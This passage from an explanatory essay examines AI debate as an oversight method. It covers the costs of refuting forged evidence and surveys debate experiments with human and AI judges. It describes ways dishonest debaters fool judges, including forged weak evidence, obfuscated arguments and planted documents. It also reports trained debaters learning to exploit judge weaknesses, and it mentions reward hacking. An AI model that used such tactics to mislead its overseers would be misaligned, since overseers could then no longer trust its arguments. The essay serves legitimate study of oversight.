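How much a document proves then depends on how often the judge errs. Suppose that only the true side has good evidence, and that the judge misjudges each side's evidence independently with probability q. If q = 0.1, the judge labels both sides correctly in 81% of cases, and a verdict for the side whose evidence alone looks good has a likelihood ratio of 0.9²/0.1² = 81. If q = 0.3, that ratio falls to 5.4. The judge gives both sides the same label in 42% of cases, and so learns nothing, and favours the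 false side in 9%. At q = 0.5 the judge's labels are no better than chance. Better forgeries move q towards 0.5, even if the true side's evidence is as good as before.

Yee's experts manufacture bad evidence whenever they lack good evidence, but real people may be more honest. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins ran laboratory experiments in which competing experts advised jurors. Contrary to the predictions of game theory, competition alone led the experts to tell the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions. Decisions improved further when the experimenters penalised lying or threatened to verify what the experts said. Both measures discourage lying, but they require someone who can establish that a statement is false.

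## Does it cost more to refute a falsehood than to produce one?

A threat to verify what people say deters liars only if someone has the resources to carry it out. Many people doubt that anyone does, and they often cite Brandolini's law, the idea that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, formulated it in January 2013. According to the encyclopedia article *Brandolini's law*, he was inspired by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which he had been reading just before he watched an Italian political talk show. He didn't base the law on any measurements, so its "order of magnitude" is a figure of speech.

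Older versions of the complaint concern the delay in correcting a falsehood or the length of the correction. Jonathan Swift wrote in *The Examiner* in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and the Truth comes limping after it", meaning that people learn the truth only after the lie has had its effect. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained in *Economic Sophisms* (1845) that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show what was missing from it.

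The statistician Andrew Gelman asked the more useful question of when the adage is true. He suggested that it might hold because it takes much less evidence to suggest that something could be true than to show that it is false, and because people who spread nonsense are often more willing to dodge corrections and attack their critics. But mathematicians often need very little time to reject a bad proof of a famous conjecture. Gelman also accepted a counterexample in Brian Wansink, a food researcher who spent decades building up a body of flawed work that critics took apart with much less effort. Refutation also looks harder than it usually is because people tend to remember the falsehoods that caught on, while most falsehoods convince nobody and need no reply.

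Gelman also distinguished proving that a claim is false from showing that the evidence for it is weak. It would be very hard to prove that beautiful parents are no more likely than others to have daughters, but it is fairly easy to show that the evidence offered for it is poor. A critic who only has to show that the evidence is weak may do less work than the person who made the claim.

### Four costs in one adage

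Brandolini's law runs together the costs of four activities:

- asserting a claim;
- forging evidence for it;
- showing that the evidence is forged;
- reaching the people who believed it.

Making a claim has always been very easy, but so is the standard reply, which is to ask for a source. If Ceglia had merely said that he owned half of Facebook, Zuckerberg's lawyers could have responded just by asking to see a contract. Someone who can't support an assertion has given others no reason to believe it, so nobody has to prove the opposite.

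A forged source defeats this reply because it supplies what the critic asked for. The critic must then authenticate the document or leave it unanswered. Asking for more support doesn't help much, since the forger can produce a second document to support the first, and the critic then has two to examine. When forging took skill and money, most people who made things up could not get past the first request for a source. When forging is easy and cheap, many more of them can. Easier forgery therefore matters more than the effort of making assertions, which could hardly get any lower.

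*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out, in discussing why corrections fail on social media, that even a perfect refutation achieves nothing with people who never see it. This last difficulty depends on who controls the audience's attention and has little to do with evidence. The refuter usually has to regain the attention of people who have already moved on.

### What professional checking costs

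Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) draws on interviews with fact-checkers around the world and indicates where their time goes. The Argentine organisation Chequeado follows eight steps, four of which are consultations with different sources. Some organisations edit a draft in up to six stages, and one requires approval from at least four editors. Africa Check's office in Senegal described finding the source of a claim as "50% of the work". A check may need only an image search, or it may take months if a government agency is slow to answer a request for records. Few published figures give the average number of hours per check, and an average would hide most of this variation.

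Fact-checkers are few and mostly short of money. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found about 6% fewer fact-check articles than in the previous year. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 74.5% had annual budgets under $500,000 and 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. During 2025, 38.3% cut staff and 23.4% added some.

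Producing a false article costs almost nothing by comparison. AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At $10 per million tokens, a common price for a leading model's output in 2025, an article of 1,000 words costs between one and two cents. A realistic picture costs a few cents. It also takes someone minutes to decide what to forge and choose a version that looks right.

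### AI-written corrections

Checkers can use the same software. The best measurements of how much it helps them come from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let developers run AI systems that propose notes, but people still do the rating.

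Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the most productive of these systems, which their team built, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed to the public, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. When at least one other writer also proposed a note on a post, the system's note came first 60% of the time. Across all writers, human and AI, the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year or so after X admitted AI writers.

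In four weeks, the system drafted notes on 76,787 posts from its largest feed and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Notes on 946 were shown, or about one for every 81 posts with drafts. Miller and colleagues did not compare operating costs. If research and drafting use 50 cents of computing per post, which is only a guess, each note shown costs about $40. That excludes the volunteers' unpaid work. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of the notes on which raters reached no consensus had fewer than ten. Miller and colleagues therefore designed much of the system to save ratings, for example by deleting notes that start badly.

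AI writers also seem to have become faster relative to people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. When it and a person both wrote notes on a post, the person's note came first 66% of the time, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. X's largest feed for AI writers now includes posts with much weaker signs of doubt, such as a user asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Still, half of the posts are more than three hours old when they arrive.

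Accuracy is harder to measure than speed, because ratings record whether people find a note helpful. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. Among raters who found fault with a note, 24% called it incorrect if it was written by AI and 23% if it was written by a human. They were more likely to call a note unnecessary if it was written by AI, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. On this evidence, AI notes are about as accurate as human ones, but nobody in the study checked each note against the facts.

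The AI notes did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, for which good published sources are plentiful. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker explain that detecting such content often takes specialised tools that their system lacked. When a draft note says that a post has taken a photograph out of context, Miller and colleagues' system requires the cited source to contain exactly the same photograph. This works well for old pictures with new captions, but a newly generated picture has no earlier original.

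AI has therefore narrowed the gap for claims that published records can settle, since the false post and the note correcting it now both take little effort to write. For forged evidence it has probably widened the gap. A forgery that once took hours of work now costs a few cents, while authenticating a document may still take telephone calls and a search of someone's archive. Forgers can also plant documents for an automated checker to find. Fact-checking organisations' answers to the International Fact-Checking Network are consistent with this. More than half had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation, but 49.6% called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge and another 42.3% a moderate one. Participants in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) considered community notes suitable for fast corrections of low-stakes claims, and thought professionals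 remained essential.

The effort needed to reach people who believe a falsehood has fallen less than the effort needed to write a correction for them. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies from 2022 to 2025. Community notes were much faster than professional checks, but many never appeared because raters did not agree, and others came too late to interrupt the early spread of a post. One of the studies found no significant difference in how much the two methods reduced misinformation, even though community notes covered far more posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines a method X introduced in February 2026, in which an AI system drafts a note and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions. This may produce better notes, but it still depends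 on the volunteers' attention.

### A checking budget

Suppose that N false claims appear in a month, that refuting one costs R, and that checkers have a budget of B. They can answer a share of

B / (NR)

of the claims, up to a maximum of 1. Take an organisation with $480,000 a year, which is more than most fact-checkers have. Its monthly budget is B = $40,000. If a check takes one person a day and costs $400, and N is 10,000, the organisation answers 100 claims, or 1%.

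If AI cuts R from $400 to $40, the share rises from 1% to 10%. If forgers also use AI to make ten times as many false claims, it falls back to 1%. The share rises only if R falls by a larger factor than N grows, and part of R may not fall at all. If authentication accounts for $150 of the $400, making all the other work free raises the share only to 2.7%.

At five cents a picture, a forger can make 20 forgeries for a dollar. Checking them all at $400 each would cost $8,000, a ratio of 8,000 to 1, compared with Brandolini's 10 to 1. If each forgery had taken a day of skilled work, the ratio would have been close to 1 to 1.

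These ratios exaggerate the checkers' difficulty, because nobody has to answer a forgery that nobody sees. Getting an audience still takes forgers some money or effort, and some false claims get far more views than others. If 1% of false claims get half of all the views, checkers who pick that 1% deal with half of the problem. Checkers can identify the right posts to some extent. Miller and colleagues' system discarded 83% of the posts in its largest feed before drafting anything, but kept about three quarters of the posts in that feed for which X eventually showed a note written by a person.

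The remaining task is too large for professional fact-checkers. In June 2026, that feed took in about 24,000 posts a day that somebody on this one network had doubted, though many needed no correction. If each of the world's 437 fact-checking projects published one check a day and worked only on this feed, they would cover 1.8% of those posts.

Repetition helps checkers because one refutation can serve many posts, although Full Fact lists highly repetitive claims among the burdens of the job. If every claim appears in k copies, and attaching an existing refutation to a copy costs almost nothing, the share of posts answered becomes kB/(NR). If 10,000 posts consist of 200 claims with 50 copies each, the organisation with $40,000 a month can refute 100 claims and answer half of the posts.

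Forgers can undo this gain by varying the copies. If each claim comes in five versions, each with its own forged document that must be checked separately, the share falls from 50% to 10%. If no two posts are alike, it returns to 1%. Varying a forgery by hand used to take almost as long as making a new one, but software can produce 50 versions as easily as one.

Checkers can sometimes avoid examining every version by refuting the claim itself. The genuine contract on Sidley Austin's server would have refuted any number of forged first pages. Without such a decisive record, checkers have to examine the documents one by one. Producing several versions is also risky for the forger, because two that contradict each other are evidence that at least one is false. But someone has to see both to notice, and a forger can send them to different audiences.

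### Why debate might escape the adage

Brandolini's law can hold even if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which is the central claim of debate between AI systems. The two seem to contradict each other, but they apply to different situations. A fact-checker faces many liars at once, has to win the attention of people who may not be listening, and leaves most false claims unanswered.

In a debate, every liar faces an opponent, and Irving and colleagues suggest using the same AI model for both sides so that the opponent is as capable as the liar. A developer who runs ten times as many debates also gets ten times as many refuters, so B grows along with N. Human judges would still be a bottleneck, like the raters on X, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict the judges' decisions and having people judge only some of the debates. The refuter also doesn't have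 to find an audience, because the judge has to read both sides before deciding.

Debate also changes how much the opponent has to refute. In human debating competitions, judges penalise a team that leaves arguments unanswered, so a team can gain an advantage by making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. Irving and colleagues instead let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the other side's arguments, so each additional lie increases the liar's risk of losing. If an opponent has an independent 20% chance of exposing each false statement, a liar escapes exposure 80% of the time with one false statement, but only about 1% of the time with twenty.

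Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find this rule unnatural. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rule Alice should win, but a judge may still believe the powerful point. Judges might therefore need explicit instructions.

### Cases built from many weak pieces

The rule works best when a conclusion needs every one of its premises, since refuting any one of them is then enough to defeat the conclusion. Irving and colleagues concede a difficulty with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice presents twelve apparently independent documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, for a combined ratio of 2¹², or 4,096. If Bob proves that one is forged and the judge simply sets it aside, the other eleven still have a combined ratio of 2,048. A judge who started at even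 odds should still be more than 99.9% confident in Alice's claim.

Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the judge can combine the pieces of evidence by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

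A forger can exploit this difficulty. If Alice can forge all twelve documents with almost no effort, she can present each one as only weak evidence. Bob can't accuse her of overconfidence in any of them without first showing that it is forged, and each document may need its own investigation. So even within the debate, refuting a falsehood can again take more effort than producing it, as Brandolini's law says.

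If Alice were caught forging one document, a sensible judge would set it aside and also suspect the rest of her documents. A rule that any proven forgery loses the debate would make one flaw decisive again, but it would also punish a debater who had cited someone else's forgery in good faith. Honest debaters would have to authenticate everything before using it, which might take them more work than it takes a liar to try again.

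A related problem, called obfuscated arguments, can arise without forged documents. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, and the honest debater cannot find the false one even when both know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a remedy that moves the burden onto the debater who made the argument. The opponent assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the first debater has to point out a mistake in those probabilities. If neither side can find a flaw, the first debater loses. The method is useful only for arguments that do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, because honest arguments that do depend on them may also lose.

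*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this condition matters. Suppose a judge should accept a claim if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of them do. If the judge should in fact reject the claim, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. With ten picks, his chance is about 94%. But if Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

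In Li and colleagues' version of debate, Bob can object that an argument of this kind is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses. To avoid this, she has to claim a comfortable majority, which forces her to tell enough lies for a random check to find one. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can solve such problems with substantially fewer checks.

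Random checks also limit what Alice gains by forging papers. If 33 of 99 genuine papers support her, she needs 99 forged ones to raise her share to two thirds of the enlarged total. Bob then has a 75% chance of picking a forgery at random from her 132 supporting papers. The more papers she forges, the more likely he is to pick a forgery, however easy forgeries are to make. But he wins only if the judge recognizes it as a forgery. If the judge recognizes one forgery in ten, Bob's chance of winning with a single pick falls from 75% to 7.5%.

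## What have debate experiments with human judges found?

An opponent who finds a forgery wins only if the judge recognizes the forgery too, so the value of debate depends on what judges notice. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have run debates with human judges, all using roughly the same design. The debaters know more than the judge about a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend, and the judge picks an answer after hearing the arguments. A judge who guesses is right half the time.

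The experiments differ in whether debaters could make up evidence, which matters when comparing their accuracy. Software checked every quotation in the two experiments with the highest accuracy. In two more recent experiments, debaters either cited web pages that the judge could not open or worked without sources.

### A story the judge has not read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first results in 2022 in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, followed by a two-turn study with a nearly identical title. People who knew a long text wrote arguments for the right answer and for a wrong answer to a question about it, and judges who had not read the whole text chose between them. The writers were allowed to make false claims. The judges did no better with the arguments than without them, even in the two-turn study, where each side could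 respond to the other. In the one-turn study, judges did improve when they saw passages someone had selected from the text.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result from longer debates between skilled debaters. The debates used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Most readers who had 45 seconds with the story had answered these questions wrongly, while everyone with unlimited time had answered them correctly. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote or quoted.

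Each debate followed these steps:

1. The judge states how probable each answer seems.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. A speech has at most 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations from the story.
4. After each round the judge revises the probabilities, then either continues or stops.

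The platform verified quotations that matched the story word for word and highlighted them. Debaters could say anything else they liked in their speeches, including lies about the story, but they could not fabricate a verified quotation.

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, both debated and judged. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the consultant's answer was wrong about half the time. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The consultancies were also developed only in June 2023, four months after debate collection began, and the participants changed in the meantime.

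Judges of human consultancies also scored worse on average than if they had ignored the consultant and answered 50%. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so answering 50% without any extra rounds would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, while judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. Even without the deduction for extra rounds, the consultancy judges would have averaged about −1.04 at best, although they picked the right answer three times out of four. They were too confident when they were wrong, and a logarithmic score drops sharply for confident mistakes.

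Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Debaters could invent quotations, but software compared every quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judges were told to trust only verified ones.

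Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations for their decisions. On 47 test questions, judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Most of that improvement did not require an opponent. A consultant who could quote the story, but who was wrong half the time, increased judges' accuracy by 18 percentage points over no help. Adding an opponent increased it by another 10, cutting the error rate from 22% to 12%. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript, perhaps because the opponent had already raised the points that mattered.

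Both experiments came fairly close to the best possible result. Michael and colleagues estimate that even perfect judging would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as right. The confidence of Khan and colleagues' judges was also a good guide to their accuracy. In static debates, discarding every judgment made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

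### Why judges chose the false answer

Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions that ended in a wrong decision and recorded what went wrong, often finding more than one cause. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the reasoning behind the decision. Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, so each percentage represents roughly 8 to 12 debates.

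Judges' errors in consultancies had a different main cause. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant hid the decisive passage and the judge never drew it out. Yet consultants quoted more than debaters did, revealing 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges saw more authentic evidence in consultancies and were still less accurate. A dishonest consultant can mislead without forging anything if the judge cannot see what the quotations leave out, just as Ceglia could use a genuine signature page to support a false contract.

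In these experiments, the right answer's advantage came mainly from refutation. The story contained more support for the right answer, but this helped the judge only when someone had a reason to present that support.

Michael and colleagues suggest why debaters could win with fewer quotations. If an opponent who knows the story leaves a claim unchallenged, the claim becomes more believable even without a quotation. Irving and colleagues' cat-and-dog game works the same way, because players who could reveal a pixel seldom have to. However, a judge can learn from an opponent's silence only if the opponent could have proved the claim false. In a dispute over unverifiable documents, an opponent may stay silent because another unverifiable document would not help.

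In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied because they thought it would help. Michael and colleagues had told judges only to find the right answer, not to punish lies, but judges usually decided strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This makes lying risky, but it also means that an honest debater can lose over a misreading.

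There was also a small sign that honest debaters had an advantage in writing time. Dishonest debaters often took longer, so the platform showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. The extra time reflects the trouble people have building a false case from a real text. Nobody measured whether language models have the same trouble, but they write so quickly that a difference would hardly matter.

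### Debaters that lied badly

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so adding an opponent made no measurable difference, probably because GPT-4 was poor at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. By comparison, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

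Developers train these models to be helpful and honest, which may make them unconvincing liars. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded the debate when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers rewrote the instructions to reduce this, and had the models write 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the most persuasive. If the debaters still argued for falsehoods less well than they could have, the 88% figure overstates the advantage of truth.

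Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them as chess players are rated. The debaters were versions of four language models with different amounts of this kind of selection, done by a model that had not read the story. More persuasive debaters were better at arguing for both right and wrong answers, but they improved more when arguing for the right one. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater was more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

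This is encouraging for debate as a way to train AI systems, because a system that learns to win would then also help the judge. But the judges in this part of the work were language models, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The labels on quotations may also explain some of the effect. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker ones were more likely to quote things that were not in the story. When judges can see which quotations are real, a debater becomes more persuasive by quoting accurately. Without the labels, the most persuasive argument might be the one with the most convincing fabricated quotations, and AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations.

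### Sources that the judge could not open

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) replaced the science-fiction stories with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argued both sides for three rounds while judges asked questions.

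Judges answered before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

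All the judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. This weakens the comparison, because the debate judges had more practice and may have been more willing to follow an argument. But accuracy before the debates was nearly the same as before the consultancies, so the debate judges did not simply know more about COVID-19.

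The debaters drew on web pages that Rahman and colleagues had collected through Google searches. Some pages were accurate and others contained misinformation, so that each side had something to cite. GPT-4o had expanded the short extracts in the search results to give debaters more material, and could have added false details in doing so. Judges could not look at any of this material, so an invented finding with a plausible web address would have looked to them exactly like a real one. AI judges were instructed to count evidence as verified if it came with a web address, even though an address doesn't show that the page contains the evidence.

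When Rahman and colleagues built the pool, accurate pages were plentiful and easy to find on the open web, but they often had to search unreliable sites or look far down the results to find misinformation. By supplying both kinds, they removed part of the advantage in number that the honest debater would normally have had, and debate still helped. A forger who can fill a website with false studies could reduce that advantage in much the same way.

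Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results also allow a rough test of whether truth is more persuasive when nobody argues against it. The figures below combine groups that they report separately.

| Consultant argues for | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Consultants, who argued without an opponent, moved judges about as far towards falsehood as towards the truth. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for false claims in 2023, but GPT-4o, given misleading sources, was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. On this evidence, true claims had no persuasive advantage of their own, and the improvement in debates came from having an opponent.

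### Debaters with no sources

The most recent experiment gave debaters the most freedom. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to debate statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as black-hole images and supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges each read one debate and were told not to look anything up.

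The debaters' instructions did not include sources or ask for any. Carro and colleagues do not describe anyone checking the debaters' claims, and they note that a debater defending a false statement has to "construct supporting evidence". Debaters could therefore invent facts, studies and figures, but only as assertions, not as forged documents.

Among 92 judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 judges in consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

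The gain in debates looks larger than it probably is. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample between people with right and wrong beliefs about the general subject, but the judges in the debates happened to start with fewer than half their answers right. A group that starts this way will tend to improve even if its members change their minds at random. If the 23 judges who switched had done so at random, 13 or 14 of them would have ended up with the right answer. In fact 19 did, so the debates probably helped, but 92 judges tossing coins would also get at least 57.6% right about once in eleven tries.

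Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That is clearly better than guessing, but about four in ten judges were still wrong, and the difference between these judges and the 80 in consultancies could be due to chance.

The false side also had a handicap that a real liar would avoid, because Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from a general position. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered commercial service in 1976. The other debater had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which many people can recognize as false once they hear the name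 Concorde. A liar free to choose a position could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the reasons for American policy, which would have fit the rest of the historical record much better.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 simulated panels of three. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the experiment. After the debate, the weighted method got only two more panels right than majority voting did.

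Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. In one group, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after a discussion, although confidence went up. Voting helps because judges make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Voting would help much less against a good forgery, because all three judges would see the same document and might well believe it for the same reason.

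### AI judges

Human judges would be a bottleneck in training, so researchers have also tested AI judges, with promising early results. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% without help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates when instructed to imitate a particular human judge, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

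Work from 2026 is more mixed. Carro and colleagues used language models as judges. After debates, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. It also fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, though possibly by chance. These judges already knew many of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be misled. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after the debates.

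According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped an AI judge only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate made no difference on code and logic problems where the critic had no such advantage. This fits the results with human judges, who did best when the debaters had read a story that the judges had not.

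Two other projects from 2026 trained models through debate. Kenton and colleagues reported that this led to less reward hacking (earning high marks without doing what the trainers wanted) than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues reported better accuracy on mathematics, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Believing forged documents too readily would be one such weakness.

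### What assigned sides and short stories leave out

All these experiments assigned debaters their sides, which can make debate look either more or less reliable than it would otherwise be. The judge knew that exactly one answer was right and that each was equally likely to be right, whereas in a real dispute both parties may be wrong. The experimenters also supplied the false answers, but real liars can choose lies that are hard to refute. On the other hand, Irving and colleagues' proposal lets a debater pick the same answer as its opponent. If honesty wins more often, training should lead debaters to stop defending false answers, and an experiment with assigned sides cannot show whether they would.

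The story experiments also gave the honest side unusually good access to evidence. The text that settled the question existed, both debaters had all of it, and it was short enough to search quickly. Facebook's lawyers had none of these benefits when they began looking for the contract that would disprove Ceglia's. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. They also limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different version of the story.

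The two experiments don't show that the loss of verified quotes caused the drop from 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates to 57.6% in Carro and colleagues', because almost everything else changed too. Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges, who had no prior beliefs about the stories. Carro and colleagues recruited people online to judge a single short debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. None of these researchers gave human judges the same debates with and without the possibility of forgery, a comparison that would isolate its effect.

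The table gives accuracy for human judges, with accuracy before the session in brackets where the experimenters measured it.

| Experiment | Task | Debaters | After debate | Comparison | Could debaters invent evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Hard questions about long texts | People | No gain | Same task without arguments | They could make false statements in their arguments |
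| Michael and colleagues | Hard questions about a hidden story | People | 84% | Consultancy 74% | No invented quotations, but false statements around them |
| Michael and colleagues | Same | GPT-4 | 78% | Consultancy 80% | Same |
| Khan and colleagues | Hard questions about a hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | Consultancy 78%, no help 60% | Yes, but software labelled invented quotations as unverified |
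| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 70.1% (63.2%) | Consultancy 60.0% (61.4%) | Yes, because judges could not open the cited pages |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | Statements about science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% (41.3%) | Consultancy 48.8% (51.3%) | Yes, with no sources required |
| Carro and colleagues, panels of three with weighted votes | Same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.3% (45.8%) | No consultancy panels | Same |

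## What happens in a debate when the judge cannot tell real evidence from invented?

In the most accurate debate experiments, the rules or the software determined whether a piece of evidence was real, so the judges only had to work out what it proved. These guarantees cover less than they seem to, and a debate about the outside world may have none.

### A liar who has to pick one lie

In the 2018 digit game, debaters could reveal real pixels but not alter them. The honest side's 88.9% success rate with six pixels also depended on a rule that made the liar commit to arguing for one wrong digit before the first pixel appeared. Irving and colleagues also ran the game without this rule. The liar could then change its aim as pixels were revealed, and it won if the judge named any wrong digit.

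| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, no commitment | Honest side wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Revealing four pixels helped the honest debater more when the liar had to commit to a false digit than revealing six did when the liar did not. If the honest debater knows that the lie is "8", it can reveal pixels where the true digit and an 8 differ. Without commitment, it has to guard against nine possible lies. Irving and colleagues scored that version in the liar's favor, playing out all nine lies for each picture and giving the liar the win if any of them worked.

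Commitment also made the order of play less important. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 90.4% when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. All the evidence was authentic, but the honest side could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

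Making debaters commit to a full account in advance probably matters even more when evidence is easy to forge. A forger who can wait for the other side's genuine records can produce new documents to explain them away, but one who has already given a full account may find that a genuine record contradicts it. The advantage true claims have in coherence therefore depends partly on who has to speak first.

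### Quotations that software checks

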